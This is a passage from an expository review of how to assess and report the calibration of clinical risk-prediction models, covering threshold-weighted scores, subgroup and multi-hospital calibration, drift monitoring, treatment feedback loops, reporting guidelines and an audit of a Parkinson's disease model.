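The clipped outcomes are b for patients with the event and a for the others, so the second term is the same for every model. For the invented patients and a range of 5% to 40%, the original model has an average loss of (0.0748 − 0.0347)/0.70 = 0.057. Correcting the risks lowers this loss to 0.054, a 6% improvement, whereas it improves the ordinary Brier score by 4%.

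The bounded score resolves the disagreement over the two tests: the sensitive test now has the lower loss, as it should. Thresholds from 5% to 20% average 12.5%. The sensitive test misses events in 1% of all patients and leads to unnecessary treatment in 40%, so its average loss is 0.875 × 0.01 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.059. The specific test's average loss is 0.093. Flores and colleagues report 0.12 and 0.18 for the same range, about twice these values, as expected from the missing factor.

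Their repeat of the whole example is less convincing. They found that the bounded score ranked the tests and models in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. But their "well calibrated" model had an ordinary Brier score of 0.17, worse than the 0.15 of the model that underestimates risk. With a million simulated patients, a strictly proper score should not rank a correct model below a distorted version of itself, so their simulation evidently differs from the original. In the original table, the model that overestimates risk has the higher net benefit at all three thresholds, which suggests that a bounded score would also rank it higher.

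Researchers still have to choose the range of thresholds, and that choice can change which strategy has the lower average loss. Over 5% to 20%, the specific test has a slightly lower loss than treating everyone (0.093 compared with 0.100). Over 5% to 15%, treating everyone is better (0.080 compared with 0.094). The two strategies are equal at a threshold of 11.6%, which is the event rate among patients with a negative specific test, as Hoessly's rule predicts. This crossing is visible on a decision curve but not in an average over the range.

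The thresholds within the range must also be weighted. The bounded score counts all thresholds between a and b equally. Other researchers have proposed smooth weights from the beta distribution, which can peak at the threshold that experts consider most likely. Flores and colleagues object that clinicians can name the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds but can't easily say how sharply the weights should fall away from the peak. This is a fair practical argument for equal weights, though clinicians who agree on 10% and only tolerate 40% might reasonably want unequal ones. Log loss is also a weighted average of the same losses, but it gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%.

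A third choice concerns what stays constant as the threshold changes. Net benefit and loss are related by

net benefit = event rate − loss / (1 − t)

At any single threshold, net benefit and the loss rank models the same way. Their averages over several thresholds can disagree because of the division by 1 − t. Net benefit gives a correctly treated patient the same value at every threshold and varies only the harm of unnecessary treatment. The loss is instead based on the assumption that the disease is equally bad for everyone and that the burden of treatment varies, including for patients who need it. The gain from treating such a patient therefore falls from 0.95 at a threshold of 5% to 0.60 at 40%.

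Flores and colleagues consider the second assumption more coherent when patients differ in how much they mind the side effects. Millard and colleagues are more cautious and recommend designing weights for the clinical situation when neither assumption fits. For most clinical papers, a decision curve over the plausible range seems better, because it doesn't require readers to accept any set of weights. The bounded score is useful when researchers need one number, for example to choose among dozens of candidate models.

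### Is calibration needed only near the threshold?

When a treatment decision depends on a single fixed threshold, large errors in predicted risks away from that threshold may do no harm. In the example with invented patients, the original and corrected models select the same 100 people at a threshold of 25%, and both have a net benefit of 0.015. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* describes net benefit as especially sensitive to miscalibration close to the treatment threshold.

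A small error in predicted risk does little harm even when it puts a patient on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, but large errors that do so can do much more. With a threshold of 10%, treating a patient whose true risk is 9% lowers the total by the equivalent of 0.011 correctly treated cases, while treating one whose true risk is 1% lowers it by 0.10.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that a model can support the best decisions even if it is calibrated only at the threshold. They require the event rate to be above the threshold among patients with predicted risks above it, and below the threshold among patients with predicted risks below it. This condition is too weak if it refers to the average in each group. At a 10% threshold, the original model meets it, with event rates of 13% among treated patients and 3% among untreated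 patients. Yet the treated group includes 300 patients with an event rate of 6%, who should not be treated. The best decisions require the event rate to be on the correct side of the threshold at every predicted risk.

They also point out that an uncertain event rate widens the range in which calibration matters. Suppose a hospital uses a 10% threshold and the overall odds of the event are half those in the development data. After adjustment for the event rate, patients whose original predicted risk was 18% are at the threshold. If the hospital doesn't know in advance which event rate applies, the model has to be well calibrated from 10% to 18%. Differences between patients' own thresholds widen the range further.

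Calibration matters less when a clinic has a fixed number of places. If it can treat 100 of the invented patients, it will choose the same 100 before and after correction. But it still needs accurate risks to know whether every place is worth filling. With 300 places and a 20% threshold, a clinic using the original model would fill them all, although 200 of those patients have an event rate of 12%.

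Calibration near the threshold is not enough when doctors tell patients their risks. If a model predicted 0% for the 700 invented patients with event rates of 3% or 6%, and 100% for the other 300, its net benefit at a 10% threshold would be 0.033, the same as for the corrected risks. But only 20% of the patients told that they were certain to have the event would have it.

A real model shows the same tension less starkly. Guidelines differ on whether the risk threshold for offering women tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues tuned a boosted-tree model to the 2% threshold. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its bounded Brier score was 18% lower than those of three other models, but its ordinary Brier score was much worse, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263. The tuned model may be the best for deciding whom to offer the drug,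 but doctors should use a different model to tell a woman how likely she is to get breast cancer.

Accurate risks also let patients apply their own thresholds. One of the invented patients might want treatment only if the risk is at least 15%. If the original model predicts a 20% risk, this patient will accept treatment, even though the event rate in that group is 12%. Patients also use predicted risks to make personal plans, as couples considering IVF do, and there is no agreed threshold for those plans. A hospital that uses a model only to trigger an alert can therefore focus on calibration across the plausible thresholds, but a hospital that shows patients their risks needs good calibration over the whole range it shows.

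## Calibration across subgroups, hospitals and time

A model that is well calibrated in one set of patients can be miscalibrated for some groups of those patients, for patients at another hospital, or for the same hospital's patients five years later. Doctors who act on its predictions also change the outcomes, so its calibration can look poor even if the model is useful, or good even if it is harmful.

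### Right on average, wrong in both groups

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk. Half belong to group A, where the true event rate is 5%, and half to group B, where it is 15%. Group A has 25 events and group B has 75, so the total is 100, as predicted. The single point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. But the predicted risk is twice the event rate in group A and only two thirds of it in group B.

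Because of this error, doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat all 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of 0. Treating only group B would give a net benefit of 0.028, equivalent to finding 28 events per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary treatment.

Separating the groups would lower the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0875. This difference is grouping loss if the model's predictors already identify the groups; otherwise, removing it requires a new predictor. Patients get the wrong risk estimate in either case, so researchers should also check groups that the model's predictors do not define.

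### Many overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires predicted risks to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap, as women, patients over 75 and patients with diabetes do. If the list contains only the group of all patients, multicalibration is the same as moderate calibration. If it contains a group for every combination of predictor values, it is the same as strong calibration.

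Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, give a general definition, which in its common binned form is

multicalibration error = largest value of |average of g × r × (y − p)|

Here g is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for others, r is 1 for patients whose predicted risk falls in a given range and 0 for others, y is the outcome and p is the predicted risk. The average is over all patients, and the maximum is over all groups and ranges. In the example, the value is 0 for everyone together but 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for each group.

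A small group contributes little to the average error across all patients. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 30%, they add 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 to the average. That is less than a sixth of group A's contribution, although the predictions for these 20 patients are four times as far off.

The weighting also explains an apparently reassuring result. Futami and Ishida studied data with incomplete labels, such as records that list confirmed cases but leave everyone else's status unknown. With a finite list of groups and ranges, the error of their estimate grows roughly as

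√(log(2 × groups × ranges) / patients)

With ten risk ranges, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the uncertainty by only 37%. But to get the average error for the patients in a group, researchers have to divide by the group's share of the sample, which multiplies the uncertainty by 50 for a group that makes up 2% of patients.

Multicalibration algorithms typically find the group and risk range with the largest calibration error, shift the predictions for those patients, and repeat until no error exceeds a limit. They have to return to groups they have already corrected, because a correction for women, for example, also changes the predictions for women over 75. In a small clinical dataset, the largest error may be due to chance, and the algorithm would then fit the predictions to noise.

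### What a small subgroup can show

Suppose researchers have only 40 patients from group A, and the model predicts 4 events among them, a risk of 10%. If the true event rate is 5%, they would expect 2 events. The 95% confidence interval for 2 events in 40 patients runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the true rate could be half the predicted risk or well above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the overestimate as a statistically significant difference, researchers would need about 240 patients from that group.

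In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in a very large database. They built random forests on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Only 7.6% of the operations were on women, so the test set contained roughly 2,600 women, of whom probably fewer than 30 died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.34 lower for women than for men, with a 95% interval from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher. The study reported no observed difference in calibration by sex, but the interval is wide enough to include a very large difference.

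A model's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups without any miscalibration. The readmission model's sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and its specificity was 11 points higher. Women had fewer readmissions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would tend to put fewer of them above the same threshold.

Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. Even if a model is calibrated in every subgroup, 20 tests at the 5% level will flag one on average. Researchers should therefore choose the subgroups in advance and report the O/E ratio with its confidence interval for each. The ICI and ECE are poor choices for comparing subgroups because chance inflates them most in the smallest groups.

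### Why hospitals differ

Hospitals are also subgroups, and their event rates can differ widely. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* examined the ovarian tumor model ADNEX in 2,489 women from 17 hospitals. Merging some of the smallest hospitals left 14 centers with 38 to 360 women each. The share of malignant tumors ranged from 16% to 72%.

Such a range does not itself mean that ADNEX is miscalibrated, because the model can give higher risks to women with more worrying tumors, and its average predicted risk ranged from 10% to 53%. Miscalibration arises from differences that the predictors do not capture. For example, cancer centers receive women whom another doctor has already judged to be at high risk, partly for reasons that are not in the model. ADNEX allows for this by using the type of center as a predictor, but cancer centers can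 also differ from one another. Hospitals may measure the predictors differently, define the outcome differently or, when the model predicts future events, treat patients differently.

A model from a similar population therefore has an advantage. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that models built on cohorts resembling the target population often had a lower ICI and a higher net benefit there. But in one cohort, models from two other places were more useful for decisions because they spread the predicted risks more widely. Similarity is a reasonable way to shortlist models, but a hospital still has to check them on its own patients.

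### A range for the next hospital

Pooling all patients into one curve hides these differences and usually makes the confidence band too narrow. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots* (2025) proposed three alternatives.

The easiest to follow is a two-stage meta-analysis. Researchers draw a separate smooth curve for each hospital and read its height at 100 predicted risks from 1% to 99%. At each of these points, they combine the hospitals' values on the logit scale:

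hospital's value = average + hospital's deviation + chance error

Hospitals with more precise curves get more weight. The analysis estimates the average and also τ, the standard deviation of the hospitals' true deviations from it. The two lead to different intervals:

confidence interval for the average hospital: average ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval for a new hospital: average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

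Suppose that at a predicted risk of 20%, the average observed risk is 25%, the standard error (SE) is 0.15 and τ is 0.5. The confidence interval runs from 20% to 31%, but the prediction interval runs from 11% to 48%. Adding hospitals narrows the confidence interval but doesn't make the hospitals more alike, so the prediction interval stays wide. With few hospitals, the prediction interval should be somewhat wider than this, because τ is uncertain.

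Another method fits one regression to all the patients and lets each hospital's curve vary around a shared one. This pulls the curve of a hospital with little data toward the average. The third method divides each hospital's patients into ten risk groups and combines the corresponding groups across hospitals, so its results depend on the grouping, as in any binned diagram.

In simulations, the two-stage method with splines and the single regression came closest to the true average curve, and ignoring the hospitals did considerably worse. The researchers also generated a million artificial patients for each of ten real hospitals, so that each hospital's true curve was known. The single regression estimated these curves best when a hospital had fewer than 500 events. With more events, a loess curve fitted to the hospital's own data could do better. The researchers recommend the two-stage method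 with splines for the average curve and prediction interval, and the single regression for individual hospitals.

The prediction intervals were generally too narrow. They came close to covering 95% of hospitals when each hospital had 200 events and the hospitals were fairly similar, but only in the range of risks where most patients fell. With 20 events per hospital, adding hospitals made the coverage worse. The interval is therefore best read as the least variation a hospital can expect.

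For ADNEX, all three methods put the average curve above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk in a typical center, though it could still overestimate risk in an individual one. Claims that a model "was well calibrated" across several hospitals usually describe only the average curve, and papers should make this clear.

### From a public dataset to hospital records

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, reported a much more severe failure. He developed five models to predict chronic kidney disease on a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and applied them to 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The Boston data came from the public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital and intensive-care records.

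| | Vellore test set | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 61 | 97 |
| Share with kidney disease | about 62% | 24% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE, best version of each model | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

All five models ranked the Vellore patients perfectly, which suggests that the dataset is too easy to show how good a model is. In Boston, they ranked patients about as well as guessing, and their predicted risks were off by roughly 70 percentage points.

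The difference in event rates can't explain most of the calibration error, although Eniolade names it as the most direct cause. If patients with the disease had looked the same in both places, and so had patients without it, a model calibrated in Vellore would have predicted an average risk of at most about 62% in Boston, so its average error could not have exceeded 39 points. A model that gave every Boston patient a risk of 100% would have an ECE of 1 − 0.237 = 0.763. Four of the five models had an ECE between 0.753 and 0.761, so they evidently classified nearly everyone as diseased.

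The AUROC is also suspicious. Eniolade defined kidney disease in Boston by an equation based on creatinine, a substance in the blood that the kidneys remove. Creatinine was also one of the models' predictors, so a model that used it sensibly should have ranked these patients well. Seven of the 24 predictors were missing in Boston, and he filled them in with typical Vellore values. Some of the others may not have matched between the two datasets. Albumin in the Vellore data is a urine test scored from 0 to 5, whereas hospital laboratories commonly report albumin in the blood, at around 3 to 4 grams per deciliter. If blood values were entered as urine scores, they would indicate that almost every patient was losing protein through the kidneys.

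The study therefore can't show how much calibration a kidney model would lose in another hospital that measured every predictor properly, or separate the effects of a different event rate, missing data and mismatched measurements. Only 23 Boston patients had the disease, and one abnormal kidney result during a hospital stay doesn't establish chronic disease, which has to last at least three months. Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test, not an estimate of performance in practice. The comparison does show that near-perfect calibration in a small public dataset gives no assurance of good calibration in other patients.

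### How models age

A model can also lose calibration in the place where it was developed. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* built a model of severe tooth loss on the 2016 round of a large American health survey and tested it, unchanged, on later rounds.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.01 | −0.36 |
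| ECE | 0.007 | 0.035 |

Discrimination barely changed, but by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than occurred. In a different national survey, the same model had an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.35, meaning it predicted too few cases. The ratio changed more between surveys than it did over eight years, and in the opposite direction.

The remedy for drift depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, all the predicted risks become too high or too low together, and shifting the intercept is enough. In structural drift, the predictors' effects change and the model needs refitting. When the researchers tested a model on later patients, the calibration slope stayed near 1 and only the intercept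 moved, as in level drift. This happened even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods, because the changes partly canceled out.

Calibration drift does not always affect treatment. Cabanillas Silva et al. (2024) found that the calibration of delirium and sepsis models had shifted but their net benefit had not. Some of the paper's authors are staff of the software company Dedalus.

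### Monitoring and scheduled updates

The simplest approach is to update a model on a fixed schedule. The American College of Surgeons, whose risk calculator was the template for the veterans' models, retrains its model for comparing hospitals every six months. Other models are updated only when there is evidence that their performance has declined. Using a model of survival with cystic fibrosis, Tanner et al. (2024) compared a strategy of considering an update whenever new data arrived with one of considering an update only after performance declined. Both strategies gave better calibration and discrimination than leaving the model unchanged.

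Davis and colleagues tested a system that recalibrates a model only when its calibration declines. They applied it to their three models across 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The system continuously updated a calibration curve with new outcomes and raised an alert when the gap between the predictions and the curve grew. It then selected recent patients who represented the new situation and applied the mildest adequate correction, from no change through a new intercept to a flexible curve. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, including twice in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery.

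These updates improved overall performance more than they reduced the differences between groups. They sometimes narrowed the gaps between men and women or between Black and white patients, and sometimes widened them. For example, suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for two groups of equal size, and the event rate in one then falls to 6%. The overall rate is now 8%, so an update based on all patients lowers everyone's predicted risk to 8%. The O/E ratios change from 0.6 and 1.0 to 0.75 and 1.25. The gap between the ratios widens, and the predictions are now too low for the group in which they had been correct.

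A monitoring system also needs to discard old data. Ebrahim showed that a hospital can keep the EDGE test up to date by storing four running totals for each risk group. In simulations, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 after 2,000 patients 99% of the time. But the totals cover the whole period since the model came into use, so years of good calibration can hide a recent problem. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients like the invented ones every quarter. A quarter with 90 events instead of the predicted 136 gives a z-statistic of −4.6 on its own. Combined with 11 earlier quarters in which the number of events matched the prediction, it gives −1.3, which is not significant. Ebrahim therefore recommends restarting the totals every month or quarter to track drift.

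*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a control chart called a CUSUM, which needs no fixed periods. It compares two explanations for each outcome: that the predicted risk is right, or that it is wrong in a way specified in advance. In the usual one-sided form,

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log(probability if miscalibrated / probability if calibrated))

Suppose the specified error matches the invented model's, so the true odds are 0.59 times the predicted odds. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the alternative risk is 12.8%. If the event doesn't occur, the total rises by log(0.872/0.8) = 0.09. If it does, the total falls by 0.45. The total never drops below 0, so a long period of good calibration can't delay a later alarm. With the invented patients' outcomes, the total would rise by about 12 per 1,000 patients. A higher alarm limit reduces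 false alarms but delays the detection of real drift.

All these methods need outcomes, which are known after 30 days for surgical deaths but only after ten years for ten-year cardiovascular risk. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration without waiting for outcomes, using summaries of new patients' data such as their average predicted risk. This method can detect a change in the kind of patients arriving. But if a new drug halves the event rate among the same kind of patients, their predicted risks stay the same and the method misses the change.

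### When treatment changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of a group of patients would have a complication without treatment. Doctors treat them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20% have the complication. A reliability diagram shows a predicted risk of 40% and an event rate of 20%, as if the model had overestimated the risk.

Recalibrating the model would harm later patients. The recalibrated model would give similar patients a 20% risk. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is 30% or more, these patients would go untreated and 40% of them would have the complication. A monitoring system that records only predictions and outcomes can't distinguish this benefit of treatment from ordinary drift.

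A model can look less accurate when doctors act on its warnings and prevent the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a septic shock warning that prompts doctors to give fluids and steroids in time. Discrimination can fall as well as calibration. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* took a published model and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged. The AUROC fell further when doctors treated these patients more often and when the treatment worked better, although the model's ability to predict the untreated outcome had not changed.

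Conversely, a model that overestimates the risk of death can look well calibrated if its predictions lead doctors to withhold care. Suppose a model predicts 80% mortality for 100 patients, of whom only 60 would die with full treatment. If doctors consider treatment futile and withhold it, 80 die. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, although 20 more patients have died than would have with full treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining could reinforce the error. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only when predicted survival is above 10%. Such patients then die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival.

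### The argument of van Amsterdam and colleagues

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyzed these situations mathematically. Their main example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival from tumor growth and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it helps most.

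The table uses invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 70% | 40% | |
| Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | 70% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Survival when only slow-growing tumors get it | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients are alive after six months, but the AUROC rises because the groups' outcomes are further apart. Anyone who monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working better.

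The change does appear in the calibration here, since predicted survival is 40% and observed survival is 20%. The paper also shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every type of patient, either the treatment has stayed the same or it has no effect on the outcome. Before doctors use the model, the predicted risk equals the event rate under the old treatment, and afterward it equals the event rate under the new one. Because the prediction has not changed, the two event rates must be equal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

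The proof covers only a very simple setting, in which the model has one yes-or-no predictor, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. With more predictors, patients with the same predicted risk can respond differently to treatment. If the new treatment lowers the risk from 40% to 20% for half of them and raises it to 60% for the rest, the average is still 40% and the model stays calibrated, even though treatment has changed a great deal. The conclusion also rests only on the predicted outcome. Stopping radiotherapy that does not prolong life would leave survival and calibration unchanged but spare patients the side effects.

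Loss of calibration doesn't prove benefit or harm, because it may be ordinary drift. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* sets out when researchers can interpret the gap between observed and predicted outcomes as the effect of a new treatment. The old model must correctly predict what would have happened to these patients under the old care, and researchers largely can't test this condition.

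### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

One response is to state which treatment a predicted risk assumes. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models predict risk under current care, which is the mix of treatments the development patients received. Such a prediction can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to treat. One model predicted a low risk of death for patients with pneumonia and asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending such patients home based on that prediction could have been fatal.

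Including the treatment as a predictor doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a cardiovascular model from New Zealand, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor changes the entry to no medication, the predicted risk falls to 11%. It falls because people who take the drugs tend to have a history of high blood pressure that the model doesn't include, not because the drugs cause heart disease.

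A patient deciding whether to have a treatment needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it. Estimating both risks is called prediction under interventions. It requires data from randomized trials, or observational data that record why some patients received the treatment and others did not.

When a model predicts risk under a stated treatment, researchers must compare its predictions with outcomes under that treatment to check calibration. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk without treatment for each of 100 patients, and doctors treat 80 of them. If 16 treated and 8 untreated patients have the event, the overall rate is 24%, but the rate among the 20 untreated patients is 40%, as predicted. This check works only if the untreated patients are comparable to the treated ones. If doctors left the healthiest patients untreated, the rate among them would be lower than the whole group's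 risk without treatment. Researchers can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but this corrects only for recorded differences between the groups. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* concludes that estimating such risks requires additional untestable assumptions.

For models that inform treatment decisions, it is still better to predict risk under a stated treatment, because a risk predicted under current care no longer applies once the model changes that care. Risks under current care remain useful for purposes such as planning bed capacity, where the prediction does not alter treatment.

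### Trials of the model's use

Correctly predicting a patient's risk under each treatment doesn't guarantee that patients will do better, since doctors may ignore or misread the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomized trials, which give randomly chosen doctors or hospitals access to the model. Comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors or hospitals shows the effect of using it. They criticize American and European regulators for focusing their guidance on monitoring predictive performance, which can't reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prediction.

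Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the best test but doubt that trials are fast enough. A trial can take several years, during which patients and treatments change, and the result may not apply to an updated model or another hospital. This is a serious objection to requiring a new trial for every recalibration, but a much weaker one to requiring a trial before the first use of a model that leads doctors to withhold care, because an undetected error in such a model can lead to deaths.

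Some models need such a trial more than others. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh said in 2025 that the British health service did not yet use models of this kind widely, and that the problem was less serious for diagnosis. A prediction from ADNEX can't change whether a tumor is already malignant, but it can affect which women have surgery and so get a definite diagnosis.

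When a trial isn't possible, a hospital needs to record more than predictions and outcomes. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three steps: whether the recommendation entered the decision, how the doctor responded, and whether the patient received the intended treatment. If 40% of high-risk patients were predicted to have a complication but only 20% did, the model's warnings may have helped prevent complications if doctors saw them and treated those patients, but something else must explain the difference if nobody opened the warnings.

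## Reporting calibration and judging a published claim

A hospital choosing a prediction model must often rely mainly on the published paper. The paper therefore has to give enough detail for readers to judge whether the predicted risks matched how often the outcome occurred, and recent guidelines specify what to report.

### What the guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist of what authors should report. The checklist replaces a 2015 version and covers both regression and machine-learning models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a companion set of questions for judging a study, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The table lists the parts of both that concern calibration, with the checklist items as explained in *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation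 & Elaboration Light)* (2024).

| Subject | What authors should report (TRIPOD+AI item) | What assessors should ask (PROBAST+AI question) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Why the sample was large enough (10); patients and events in each analysis (21) | Was the sample size reasonable? (evaluation 4.2) |
| Measures | At least discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots (12e) | Were the measures appropriate, for example calibration, discrimination and net benefit? (evaluation 4.7) |
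| Test patients | Differences from the development data (16, 20c) | Did researchers test beyond the development data (evaluation 4.1), avoid leaks between datasets (4.5) and repeat every modeling step when resampling (4.6)? |
| Rebalanced data | Reasons, method and any later recalibration (13) | Did researchers recalibrate the model (development 4.4) and test it on data without rebalancing (evaluation 4.4)? |
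| Risk groups | The thresholds and the reasons for them (15) | No separate question |
| Results | Estimates with confidence intervals, overall and for key subgroups; plots with smooth curves and the distribution of predicted risks (23a) | No separate question |
| Recalibration | The method (12f), the updated model and its performance (24) | Assess the updated model as a newly developed one too |

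Under the checklist, researchers are expected to report a calibration plot but don't have to report an intercept, a slope or an O/E ratio. Assessors can also accept very little evidence of calibration. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models for patients with an infection related to peritoneal dialysis. Three met the basic PROBAST criterion for calibration, one of them with only a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. None came with a calibration slope and intercept.

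The STRATOS guidance is more specific. Its published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four essentials:

- the AUROC
- a reliability diagram
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the event

The guidance assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, as the Brier score is, and it should either leave out the consequences of errors or weigh them correctly. Seventeen measures met both. Only the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the event, met neither.

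The guidelines differ on confidence intervals. The TRIPOD+AI checklist calls for them on every performance measure, whereas Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for clinical utility, where statisticians dispute their use. Otherwise the three documents agree closely, but Collins, Moons and Van Calster helped write all of them, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

In the June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues urged leading journals to make transparent reporting of calibration a condition of publication. They also want researchers to check calibration near the thresholds that doctors use. They say that calibration carries over to new settings better than measures such as accuracy. That is doubtful, because the COVID-19 model's average predicted risk could be about 25 percentage points off in a new region.

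None of these documents has legal force. Moons and colleagues propose that medical-device regulators use PROBAST+AI when a company submits software based on a prediction model, and name the US Food and Drug Administration as a potential user. Their proposal doesn't show that any regulator requires evidence of calibration, and they describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated.

### How often papers report calibration

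Recent reviews find that most studies do not report calibration. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, on kidney transplants, 70 of 156 reports of models (45%) assessed calibration, and only 11 gave a calibration slope or intercept. In *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, 31 of 69 studies (45%) assessed calibration. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, on sepsis after major abdominal surgery, 9 of 45 studies (20%) included an explicit calibration analysis. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* found calibration results in fewer than half of its 26 studies and decision curves in three.

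Most studies of models that hospitals have put into use also did not evaluate calibration. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found that researchers had evaluated it in 32% of development studies, 40% of external validations and 29% of impact studies.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of 91 studies, found that the most common methodological concern was failure to assess calibration. In a few studies, the researchers reported assessing calibration but gave no results. Only 11 studies mentioned following the TRIPOD reporting checklist, although 79% were published after its first version. This suggests that a checklist has little effect if journals don't enforce it.

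Many of the studies that report calibration use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults* found it in 16 of 24 studies, though 14 of these also had a calibration plot. In *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children*, 8 of 15 studies used the test, and some judged calibration acceptable only because the p-value was above 0.05. Reviewers can make the same mistake, as in the cardiovascular review, which puts "well calibrated" directly after a p-value of 0.43.

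Papers at machine-learning conferences rarely use scores that depend on the size of the predicted probabilities. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. The most common measure was accuracy at the general machine-learning conference and the fairness conference, and AUROC at the health conference. These figures don't directly measure how often papers check calibration, since a paper could include a reliability diagram without either score.

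### Auditing a claim about Parkinson's disease

In *Can smoking history, peripheral inflammation, and nutritional status discriminate Parkinson's disease?*, Liu, He and colleagues (July 2026) presented a model that estimates the probability that a person has Parkinson's disease from smoking history and two blood-test indices, one of inflammation and one of nutrition. They described its calibration as "acceptable but imperfect", citing Brier scores of 0.185 in the development data and 0.188 in the validation data. They also reported a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value above 0.05 in the development data.

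The choice of participants is the most serious problem. The study compared 1,135 Parkinson's patients with 1,086 healthy people, so 51% of the sample had the disease. That share reflects how the researchers assembled the sample, not how common Parkinson's is among the people a doctor would test. The paper's worked example is a person with a predicted risk of about 65%. If 2% of people screened at a clinic had Parkinson's, adjusting for that rate would lower the predicted risk to about 3%. Even that estimate assumes that people without Parkinson's at the clinic resemble the study's healthy controls.

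The number of events is adequate. Liu and colleagues randomly set aside 325 people with the disease and 341 without for validation, which exceeds the rule of thumb of 200 of each. However, they justify the sample size only by citing a formula for survival studies with competing risks, although their study had no follow-up. The validation group also came from the same sample as the development group, so it couldn't reveal a wrong event rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't replace external validation.

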